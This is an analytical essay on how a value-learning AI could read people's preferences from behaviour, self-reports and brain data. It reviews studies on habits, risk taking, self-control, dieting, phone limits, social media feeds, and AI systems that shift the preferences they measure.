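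Research on cue-approach training, in which people respond quickly and without reward when a neutral cue accompanies certain items, comes closer to routine behaviour. Botvinik-Nezer, Salomon and Schonberg (2019) explain in *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity* that the training can shift preferences for months. They scanned 36 people and found that activity in value-related prefrontal regions had increased immediately after training. Repeatedly responding to something may be enough to change both people's choices and the brain signals that a learner would use to check them.

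### Checking for a habit

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a woman watches television every night out of habit. The direct test is to devalue the outcome, perhaps by finding an evening when nothing she wants to watch is on. If she still turns on the television and sits through two hours of repeats, habit is a good explanation. But she may want the sound of voices in the house, in which case the learner has devalued the wrong outcome.

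The learner could also see what happens when something interrupts the routine. Neal and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who moved house became freer to act on their goals because the old cues were gone. If the woman spends a month in a flat with the television in another room and hardly turns it on, the old sofa was probably prompting much of her viewing. But walking to another room also takes more effort, so a small drop in viewing would be weak evidence.

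A third option is to collect reports before the behaviour starts. Someone who has never drunk coffee can't base her opinion of it on a coffee habit. If her rating rises after six months of drinking it daily, self-perception could be the reason, but she may also have acquired the taste.

Comparing ratings from before and after also brings back Chen and Risen's problem. People who take up coffee will tend to be those who liked it more than their first rating showed, so their second rating would probably be higher even if drinking it had no effect on them. The learner would need either a second rating taken before people start, or a situation where chance decides who starts.

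### Habits that people want to have

None of these tests shows that a habit is worthless to the person who has it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe habits as repetitions of what has often been rewarded in a given context, so many habits began as ways of getting something the person wanted. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. If that is right, much of this behaviour may still serve a current goal.

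People also build habits on purpose. Wood told Miller that successful recyclers had made recycling easy, for instance by keeping the bin in the kitchen instead of the garage. They can still care about waste even though they no longer have to think about each bottle.

A woman who wants to stay fit might spend a winter training herself to put on her running shoes as soon as the alarm goes off. One wet morning she expects to hate the run, but she puts the shoes on without thinking. By the devaluation test, she is acting out of habit, like the cinema regular with his stale popcorn. But she built the routine for mornings like this one, and a learner that ignored habits when estimating her values might let her sleep in.

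## Risk taking, where the measures disagree

Brain, behaviour and self-report measures often disagree. This can happen because the measures are unreliable or assess different things, but a value learner might take it as a sign of a real conflict between one person's motives, such as wanting to be careful with money but finding it hard to resist a bet. Willingness to take risks is the best-studied example of disagreement between the measures.

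Suppose an AI system is investing a woman's pension and needs to know how much risk she is willing to take. It could ask her, as financial companies often do with their clients (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*). It could find out how often she gambles, smokes or drives too fast. Or it could offer her a series of bets and see which she accepts.

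Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared three kinds of risk-taking measure. They used data from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. For the first kind, people rated their willingness to take risks, in general or in one area of life. For the second, they reported how often they did risky things, such as drinking. For the third, the behavioural measures, they made choices about gambling, investment and insurance.

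In the 28 surveys that included more than one measure, the average correlation between measures was 0.17. Self-ratings correlated with each other at 0.41, frequency measures at 0.21 and behavioural measures at 0.20. Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or less. At a correlation of 0.1, one measure accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other, so the AI could infer almost nothing about how the woman would bet from her self-rating.

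### A general factor based on self-reports

Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking in a single day. These are the average correlations, adjusted for age, sex and location:

| | Self-ratings | Reported risky activities | Behavioural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | | |
| Reported risky activities | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

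The behavioural tasks hardly agreed even with each other. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

Frey and colleagues nevertheless extracted a general factor of risk preference, R, much as psychologists do for intelligence. Their model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was also stable. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their R scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.85.

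But Frey and colleagues found that R explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. A learner that kept only the measures that agreed would drop the tasks and keep only self-reports, because the smoking and gambling measures were self-reports too. R may reflect a real and lasting attitude to risk, but some of it could also be a lasting way of answering questionnaires. Its stability over six months doesn't distinguish between the two.

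### Two risk tasks in a brain scanner

Brain data might have settled which of the other measures to believe. For *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* (2020), Tisdall, Frey and colleagues scanned 116 of the Berlin participants while they did two common risk tasks. In one, participants earned 5 cents for each pump of a virtual balloon but lost what they had earned on it if it burst. In the other, they accepted or rejected 144 gambles, each with an equal chance of winning one amount and losing another.

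People who pumped more did not accept more gambles. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.09, 95% confidence interval about −0.33 to 0.02), so even a moderate positive relationship between the two tasks is very unlikely in this group.

The researchers focused on three brain regions that earlier studies had linked to risk: the nucleus accumbens, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. On average, the nucleus accumbens was more active during risky choices than safe ones in both tasks. But people with a strong response in one task didn't reliably have a strong response in the other. The correlation between tasks was 0.22 for the nucleus accumbens, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It was slightly negative for the other two regions.

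Brain activity was related to choices only within the same task. People with more activity in the nucleus accumbens during the gambles, for example, accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.42), even though risky choices raised activity there on average. A learner that took strong activity there as a sign of a taste for risk would have ranked these people the wrong way round. Activity during the balloon task was unrelated to how many gambles people accepted, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.07.

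Tisdall and colleagues also compared brain activity with R and seven narrower factors, such as financial risk taking and impulsivity. The 48 correlations averaged 0.001 and ranged from −0.21 to 0.23, and none was significant after correction. Other kinds of brain data may be more closely related to risk preference. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that the brain's wiring is linked to the impulsive side of risk preference. But the scans of brain activity did not help a learner decide between the woman's self-rating and her bets.

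### How much of the gap is measurement error

Random error makes any two measures agree less than they should. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from error. Errors that are unrelated to each other add nothing to what two measures have in common, but they do make each set of scores more spread out, which lowers the correlation:

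observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Even if the two reflected exactly the same trait, we should expect them to correlate at only √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. If the observed correlation is 0.1, correcting it for unreliability gives 0.1 / 0.39, or about 0.26.

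That is a big improvement, but a correlation of 0.26 still accounts for only 7% of the variation. The correction has a much smaller effect on correlations between self-ratings and reported risky activities, because the activity reports have an average reliability of 0.60. It raises a correlation of 0.1 to only about 0.17.

Behavioural tasks are often unreliable because psychologists designed them for experiments, as Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) explain in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" is printed in green. Because this effect varies little from person to person, the task works well in experiments but is unreliable for measuring how people differ.

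Suppose the mismatch slows people by an average of 100 milliseconds, the slowing varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 35 milliseconds. The reliability is then 20² / (20² + 35²), or 0.25. Giving everyone four times as many trials would quarter the error variance and raise the reliability to 0.57. A learner that uses such tasks should therefore make them much longer than most researchers do.

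But unreliability can't be the whole explanation. Tisdall and colleagues' participants did each task in two halves, and their choices in the two halves correlated at 0.62 for the balloons and 0.84 for the gambles. With those reliabilities, the two tasks could have correlated with each other at 0.72 or more if they had measured the same thing.

Bagaïni and colleagues also tested whether reliability explained why some pairs of measures agreed better than others. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement, compared with 7.5% for whether the two measures were of the same kind and 11.2% for whether they concerned the same area of life.

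This is consistent with the calculation above. If all measures were equally unreliable, error would lower every correlation but explain none of the differences between them. But reliability varied widely, from 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking. If error were the main reason for disagreement, the more reliable measures should have agreed noticeably better, but they agreed hardly any better.

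### Different questions and different opportunities

The measures may disagree because they measure different things. People draw on past behaviour when they rate their general willingness to take risks, so a woman might think of a skiing holiday. There is no particular reason for her rating to match how she then bets on a balloon in a task. The measures also cover different lengths of time. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers far more of someone's life than one laboratory session.

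How often people take risks also depends on opportunity. Bagaïni and colleagues give the example of car ownership, which affects how often people take risks without affecting their appetite for them. Someone who doesn't own a car can't drive it recklessly, however much she might enjoy it. They add that addiction can keep people smoking or drinking for reasons that have little to do with risk.

A laboratory task gives everyone the same opportunity, but differences other than risk preference can affect their choices. For example, people may reject a good bet because they have trouble with the arithmetic. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory rated themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. Behavioural tasks showed no such relationship on average,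 but results varied widely between tasks, partly because of how each task presented the choices.

Dang and colleagues also point out that tasks usually measure how well people can do, while questionnaires measure what they are usually like. In one study they cite, people with manipulative or callous personalities rated themselves as less empathetic but did no worse on reliable tests of empathy. They apparently could understand other people's feelings but usually didn't try to. Both measures could be right about these people, even if they had no conflicting motives.

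### Self-control

Self-control seems more likely than risk taking to involve inner conflict, because it means resisting a temptation for the sake of a goal. But its measures disagree about as much as those of risk taking. *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined results from 282 samples with 33,564 participants. Self-report questionnaires correlated at 0.50 with each other, but only at 0.10 with tasks such as the Stroop and 0.15 with tasks that offered a small reward now or a larger one later. Duckworth and Kern didn't correct these figures for unreliability, so the true relationships are probably stronger.

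Parents, teachers and others who knew the participants also rated their self-control. These ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.48, so observers partly shared people's opinions of their own self-control. The observers' ratings correlated at only 0.14 with the Stroop-like tasks and 0.21 with the tasks about waiting for a reward. If the tasks had measured impulses that people failed to report, observers might have noticed the effects, and these correlations might have been higher.

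In *Correlation Database of 60 Cross-Disciplinary Surveys and Cognitive Tasks Assessing Self-Regulation* (2021), Mazza, Smyth and colleagues gave 522 people about ten hours of online tests. The average correlation between a survey score and a task score, ignoring signs, was 0.049. With that many people, the same average would be about 0.035 by chance if the scores were unrelated.

The surveys agreed better with each other, with an average correlation of 0.202, but some of that agreement came from repeated questions. Two scales that correlated at 0.88 both included a question about whether people would enjoy water skiing. A learner could easily mistake their agreement for independent evidence that someone likes excitement.

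Some researchers prefer surveys to tasks. According to *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, earlier work by the same team found that surveys predicted real-world outcomes better. Friedman and Banich (2019), in *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, replied that the case for preferring surveys was probably overstated and that researchers need both. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* likewise concludes that surveys and tasks assess different aspects of control, and that poor reliability isn't the only reason they disagree. If so, averaging them into one score would discard information about both.

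### Stated and enacted values

Risk taking and self-control are not quite values in the sense of guiding principles. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested Schwartz's ten values directly. They recruited 55 Americans and analysed answers from the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants completed a values questionnaire. Then, for each of more than 100 dilemmas from Reddit, they chose among four actions, each meant to express a different value.

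The questionnaire and the choices correlated at 0.41, which Huang and colleagues call a "knowledge-action gap". But they calculated this figure from the group's average scores on the ten values, so it doesn't measure how well each person's choices matched that person's answers. With only ten data points, the rough 95% confidence interval is also very wide, from −0.3 to 0.8.

The choices weren't really actions either, because participants only said what they would choose, with nothing at stake. When the same dilemma came up twice in a session, they gave the same answer 69% of the time. Language models wrote the options, and some were better advice than others. In one dilemma, a separated mother is upset that her three-year-old will meet his father's new girlfriend at a party. One option is to remind the father of the family traditions they both agreed to uphold. Someone who cares deeply about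 tradition might still think that's a bad way to handle the conversation.

Huang and colleagues put the same questions to ten language models and found a similar gap, with an average correlation of 0.32. The models' choices in the dilemmas also matched the human averages almost perfectly (0.99). The models may have picked up human inconsistencies from their training data, or certain options may have appealed to nearly everyone, whatever their values. If the second explanation is right, much of the gap comes from the test.

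### Disagreement across people and conflict within one person

Like the smokers' correlations, nearly all of these compare people with one another, so they can't show whether any one person is conflicted. Suppose everyone in a town bets £20 a week more than they would like to. Everyone there has a conflict, but the amounts they want to bet and the amounts they actually bet still correlate perfectly, because adding the same amount to everyone's bets doesn't change the correlation.

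Measures of risk taking can also disagree when a person feels no inner conflict. One man calls himself adventurous because he climbs mountains, but gambling bores him. His neighbour calls himself cautious because he would never ride a motorbike, but he plays poker for money every Friday. The first man ranks higher on self-rated risk taking, and the second ranks higher on betting.

Conflict could still contribute to the low correlations if self-ratings reflected what people resolve to do and bets reflected what tempts them. Then different betting tasks should agree once we allow for error. Bagaïni and colleagues' results partly fit this idea, because their behavioural measures correlated at 0.20, close to the maximum of about 0.25 that their average reliability allowed. However, those measures all concerned money and may have agreed because they were so similar. Tisdall and colleagues' two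 tasks were more reliable but didn't agree at all, which is hard to explain if both measured the same temptation.

Measurement error alone would make many people look conflicted about risk. If self-ratings and bets measured the same trait but correlated at only 0.39 because of error, about 37% of people would score above average on one and below average on the other (assuming normally distributed scores). At a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 47%.

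Suppose that 10% of people really are conflicted about risk and, generously, that all of them get opposite results on the two measures. If 37% of everyone else also gets opposite results, such a result raises the probability that someone is conflicted from 10% to only 23%. If mismatched questions raise the 37% to 50%, that probability falls to 18%.

Following one person over time would be more informative. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which changes in a person's performance on an impulse-control task predicted how much they snacked in the next hour, although differences between people on the same task didn't predict snacking. Relationships within a person can also be weak. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, the few significant correlations between changes in people's task scores and changes in their self-reports were only 0.06 to 0.10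 in size.

If the woman with the pension calls herself cautious but keeps pumping until her balloons burst, the AI shouldn't assume that part of her wants a riskier portfolio. She may not mind losing a few cents on a balloon. The AI would need some sign of conflict, such as regret or an attempt to stop herself.

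## Dieting and phone use, where people are divided

People who go on a diet, or put a time limit on their own phone, are trying to stop themselves from doing something they expect to want. Such attempts give a value learner better grounds for thinking that a person's motives conflict, and the studies of risk taking had no evidence of them. The learner still has to decide which motive to serve.

### Dieters choosing food in a scanner

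Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, studied 37 people who said they were dieting. In an fMRI scanner, participants rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The researchers then picked a food each participant had rated neutral for both, and asked whether the participant would rather eat each of the other foods instead. At the end, the researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random.

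Hare and colleagues compared 19 "self-controllers" with 18 other dieters. *Can we have a second helping?* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-controllers used self-control in more than half of the choices that called for it, by refusing tasty but unhealthy food or accepting healthy food they disliked. Their health ratings also predicted their choices better than their taste ratings did. The other dieters met none of these conditions and chose by taste alone.

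In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was higher the more people wanted to eat a food. It reflected both health and taste ratings in the self-controllers, but only taste ratings in the others. Hare and colleagues concluded that the brain combines health and taste into one value signal. They rejected an earlier proposal that a patient valuation system competes with an impatient one.

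If they are right, a learner can't expect to see the conflict in this signal, because the signal will match the choice whether or not the person struggled over it. The difference between the groups is also less surprising because the researchers had sorted people by how much health affected their choices. Any brain region that tracks choices would therefore tend to respond differently to health in the two groups.

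Scholz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the researchers relaxed the definition to include 15. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex again tracked choices in both groups. It reflected health ratings only in the self-controllers, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.093). The original study had not tested that difference.

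The evidence was weaker for the original explanation of how people resist temptation. Hare and colleagues had found that the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to working memory and mental control, was more active when people resisted than when they gave in. They measured activity at a single point in the region for each person. Scholz and colleagues got the same result when they picked the point where each person's activity differed most between resisting and giving in. But the same method also found a difference in white matter, the brain's wiring, where they expected none. When they averaged over the whole region, the effect disappeared. However, *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2018) had linked the region to self-control over food in 41 female students, so its role is still unsettled.

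### Paying for a limit on oneself

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for self-control problems by letting people limit their own future phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

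A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most people could "snooze" a limit to get more time, though usually after waiting two to 20 minutes.

Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set limits tight enough to cut into their earlier use and still had them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps. Three weeks after the limits began, participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep them for another three weeks.

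The limits people set for themselves would have cut their earlier use of all apps by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed the limits. Someone could set a limit on Monday and override it on Tuesday night, so the record of a single activity contains evidence of both motives.

To estimate how much phone use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which the apps are more attractive at the time than they seemed in advance:

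value at the time = value in advance + γ × time spent.

Here γ is the strength of temptation, and if it is zero, people have no self-control problem. The researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation. They also found evidence that phone use is habit-forming. People they paid to cut down for three weeks still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. When the model includes habit, permanently removing temptation would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

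That figure depends on simplifying assumptions and on data from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. However, most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates of self-control problems.

### Why a limit is better evidence than a low correlation

Someone whose motives don't conflict has little use for such a limit. If a woman wants 20 minutes of YouTube tomorrow evening, and expects to want the same then, she can watch for 20 minutes and stop, and a limit could only get in her way. Giving up money for a limit makes sense if she expects to want more tomorrow than she now thinks she should have.

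Self-ratings and bets can easily have a low correlation without any conflict, as they did for risk taking. A limit that someone sets on their phone use is more informative because we can compare their plan with their later behaviour, in minutes.

People might still accept a limit for other reasons. Carrera and colleagues warn that people sometimes take up such offers by mistake or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used the limits most also tended to report more signs of phone addiction. But the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this encouragement.

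Turning down a limit is weaker evidence that someone has no conflict, because people don't always foresee temptation. Participants who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly have to rely on clicks and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well these match what users say they want in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, linger or otherwise engage.

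Users were slightly keener to see more tweets like the algorithm's choices than like the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the most recent (by 0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So behaviour and self-report disagreed about political tweets, but these averages can't show how many users felt torn, if any did.

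People may watch little of what they say they want partly because their feeds offer little of it. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that adjusts a social media feed as people reflect on what they are watching. Its users spent 59% of their viewing time on content they had asked to see more of, compared with 21% for people using a baseline version.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a news app. The interests people had selected only partly matched their clicks, though the match was better than chance. Park's possible explanations include habit, breaking news and the app's design, all of which could apply even if readers were not divided.

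Interviews can help show whether people recognise a conflict. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to react to eight posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers studied 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin. They excluded people without this gap, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

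Many of the 20 said that the algorithms behind their feeds favoured engagement, while they cared about quality. One complained that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many more in their feed. That person may have been fighting an urge to read about conspiracies, or may have liked one post as a joke.

### Four signs of inner conflict

A learner should check whether a disagreement recurs in the same person before treating it as inner conflict. Someone who plans a quiet evening and then spends three hours on the phone may have had bad news from home. The disagreement should also persist when both measures are reliable and based on plenty of data about the same activity, such as how long someone wants to spend on Facebook and how long they do spend.

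The person should recognise the conflict when the learner describes it, and should have done something to restrain one of the motives, such as deleting an app or leaving a bank card at home. Either sign alone could mislead, since people may agree with an interviewer out of politeness or delete an app to save space, but all four signs together are hard to explain without a conflict.

Many of Allcott's participants come close to showing all four signs. They kept and snoozed limits over several weeks, and an app timed their use. More than half said at the start that they used their phones too much, and most set limits when they could. Hare's dieters had recognised a goal and were trying to act on it, but they were observed in a single session, so we can't tell whether their lapses recur. The woman with the pension has so far shown none of the signs. A learner that requires all four will miss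 some people, including those who have stopped trying to resist.

### Choosing between the planner and the impulse

Evidence of conflict doesn't show which motive the learner should favour. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes digital self-control tools as enforcing the present self's wishes on the future self, and notes that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more. How strict a tool should be depends on how much the future self's wishes count.

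Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, side with the planner. They imagine a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will move the bowl. A host who goes by what the guest eats will refill it. Similarly, a platform built only to make its users happy can harm them if it treats everything they watch as something they want.

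In their model, a planning self wants to watch another video with probability q after each one, until it has had enough. An impulsive self keeps the session going with probability p after each video, even when the planner wants to stop. Each video is worth v on average to the planner until then and nothing afterwards, and always uses up time worth W. For someone who visits the platform, the expected results are:

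videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the planner = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. On one feed, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so the user watches ten videos, wants all of them and gains 10. On another, q is 5/6 and p is 0.8. She again watches ten videos but wants only six. She gains 6 from those and loses 4 on the rest, for a total of 2. A platform that records only visit length can't distinguish the two feeds.

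If the platform makes the second feed more compulsive by raising p to 0.85, she will watch nearly 12 videos and gain only about 0.3. Once p passes 0.857, her expected benefit is negative and she stops visiting. Her engagement would therefore rise steadily with p until that point, then drop to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to get a warning before that happens, such as asking people about unwanted time on the platform or checking whether they leave as soon as it suggests a break. But these methods help the platform serve the planner, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat as the person's "actual" ones. If the learner also counted 3 units of enjoyment for each of the four unwanted videos, the second feed would beat the first by 14 to 10, with no change in what anyone watched. The 31% estimate for phone use likewise uses people's advance plans as the standard.

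Planners can be wrong, too. Hare and colleagues relied on participants' own health ratings, so a dieter who mistakenly thought nuts were unhealthy would have shown "self-control" by refusing them. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) also reports that users' perceptions of content don't always match the quality of the information.

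When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the new feeds contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same, and the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by those opponents. Users may have had good reasons for wanting this, but their considered answers still showed partisan bias.

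A plan may also express other people's wishes. A young man might block a dating app every night because his family would disapprove of the men he meets there. He recognises the conflict, has had it for years, and pays for the blocking software. He could meet all four conditions, and many people would still hope that he acts on the impulse. Whether reflection should override impulse at all is an ethical question.

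### Conflicts that agreement hides

Agreement between the measures doesn't rule out a conflict, because one motive may dominate all of them. Among Hare's less successful dieters, taste ratings, choices and the brain's value signal all favoured tasty food. A learner with only those three measures would have concluded that these people wanted to eat what they liked, and would have missed that they had joined the study as dieters.

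The planning side can also dominate. After years of strict dieting, a woman might refuse cake every time, call it disgusting and show little brain response to it, even though her doctor wants her to gain weight. The learner might find out more by asking whether she ever misses eating with her friends.

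## AI systems that change the preferences they measure

A value learner acts on its estimates, and its actions can affect the next set of measurements. Suppose the learner behind a video app estimates that a man is interested in politics, so the app shows him more political videos. He watches more of them because they fill his feed. When he fills in a survey about his interests, politics comes to mind first. After a year, he may really care more about politics than he used to. His behaviour and his answers now agree with the estimate, but the app helped produce that agreement.

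The app influenced the measurements by selecting his options, affecting how he answered, and changing what he wanted. These effects can happen separately, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing about another.

### Twenty rounds of influence

Suppose that both measures of the man's interest in politics run from 0 to 1. His behaviour starts at 0.5 and his self-report at 0.2, perhaps because he watches some political videos but doesn't think of himself as a political person. The system favours 0.8, and each round of recommendations moves both measures a tenth of the remaining distance towards it. In the first round, behaviour rises to 0.53 and self-report to 0.26. After n rounds,

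measure = 0.8 − 0.9^n × (0.8 − starting value).

After 20 rounds, 0.9^20 is about 0.12, so behaviour is at about 0.76 and self-report at about 0.73. The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.04. A learner that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would be more confident than before, even though both estimates have moved away from the man's starting preferences.

The gap shrinks to 0.3 × 0.9^n after n rounds, whatever value the system favours. If the system had favoured 0.3, which lies between the two starting values, the gap would also have fallen to 0.04.

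If the system pushes everyone towards 0.8 at the same rate, the correlation across people between behaviour and self-report stays the same, because every score's distance from 0.8 shrinks by the same proportion. But a personalised system may push each person towards a different level. Suppose that behaviour and self-report initially correlate at only 0.1, and that the favoured levels are unrelated to the starting scores but vary as much between people. After 20 rounds, each score is about 88% favoured level and 12% starting score, and the two measures correlate at 0.98. People's behaviour then correlates at only 0.14 with their behaviour at the start.

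### Showing people only some of the options

A system can produce misleading agreement without changing anyone's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used simulated users who were more likely to choose an item if they liked it or if the feed contained a lot of it. In a simple version of their model,

probability of choosing a type of item ∝ its share of the feed × e^(liking).

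Suppose a woman likes cooking videos one unit more than political ones. On an evenly split feed, she picks cooking about 73% of the time. If political videos make up 80% of the feed, she picks politics about 60% of the time, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.72) is 0.60. A learner that ignored the make-up of the feed would infer that she preferred politics. If she were then asked what she mostly watched, she would truthfully say politics, which would match the learner's mistaken inference.

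The learner can correct for this if it records what it displayed and has a good model of how people choose. But if gardening videos never appear, no correction can show how much she would like them.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that if users saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm, their attention would spread more evenly across accounts they had already shared posts from, instead of concentrating on the ones that similar users favoured. This difference in behaviour comes from the feed and doesn't require any change in users' tastes.

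### Drafts that people leave alone

Writing assistants can change what people report about themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on three political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on each person's rating, bullet points or own paragraph, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor.

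Many of the drafts may have been accurate enough to need no edits. But a rating doesn't include reasons, so a model that expands a rating into a paragraph has to add them. A value learner that later read the paragraph would treat those reasons as the person's own. If the learner used the same model, it might also predict them very easily.

An assistant can also affect what people think as they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined 1,291 writing sessions and found that people using an opinionated assistant shifted from recalling their own ideas to judging and elaborating on its suggestions. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed both the opinions people wrote and the attitudes they expressed afterwards. One explanation, from Bem's self-perception theory, is that people who have just presented an argument as their own may infer that they believe it.

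### An AI's portrait of 20 people

An AI system that converses with people can affect both what they say about their values and the values themselves. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions did not include finding out their values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages, on topics ranging from gaming to burnout. They also completed a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire that divides values into 19 types instead of ten.

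An AI then used the chats to predict each person's answers. Its predictions correlated at about 0.58 with people's own scores on the 19 values. They came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time, while random guesses would do so 44% of the time if people used all six answers equally. The AI did badly on wealth. In one case, it took a man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being rich.

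In a blind comparison, five of the 20 people preferred the chart of their values based on the AI's predictions to the one based on their own answers. If the two charts had been equally convincing, we would expect about ten to do so. But five is still enough to raise the question of whether the AI's predictions captured something the questionnaire missed.

In some cases it probably had. One of the five realised she had misread questions about leadership, which the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle and that she might be more opinionated if she took the survey again. A third thought the AI had done best on the questions he found most ambiguous.

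Other reactions look more like persuasion. After the blind comparison, participants read the AI's reasons for each prediction. One man had rated his desire for a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI had predicted 2 because the subject never came up in his chats. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The AI's explanation made him doubt his own answer, even though its only evidence was his silence.

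Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, discuss the same 20 people and call such changes of mind automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. One man's remark in an interview is weak evidence of how often this happens, and it doesn't show that his view of national security changed for long.

Five people chose the AI's chart before reading its written reasons, so those reasons can't explain their choice. But they had already spent a month talking to Day, and earlier in the interview they had seen an AI-made map of their conversations and rated answers that an AI had written in their voice. Any of this could have affected how they saw themselves. Everyone in the study had these experiences, so there was no comparison group without them.

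If the woman corrected her answers about leadership and the man changed his answer about security from 5 to 2, both changes would bring their questionnaire answers closer to the AI's predictions. The correlation would rise, but it would not show that the woman's change fixed a mistake while the man's may have introduced one.

Researchers could test for persuasion by giving some people a fluent explanation of a deliberately wrong prediction. If people accepted it nearly as often as explanations of the real predictions, their acceptance would be weak evidence that the real predictions were accurate. Researchers could test for misreading by clarifying the questions and having people answer again without seeing any predictions.

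### Field experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on social media can show whether a widely used system changes what people say and do. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports results for the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

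People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who didn't switch to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and more likely to follow conservative accounts (12%, compared with 8%). An index combining their views on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

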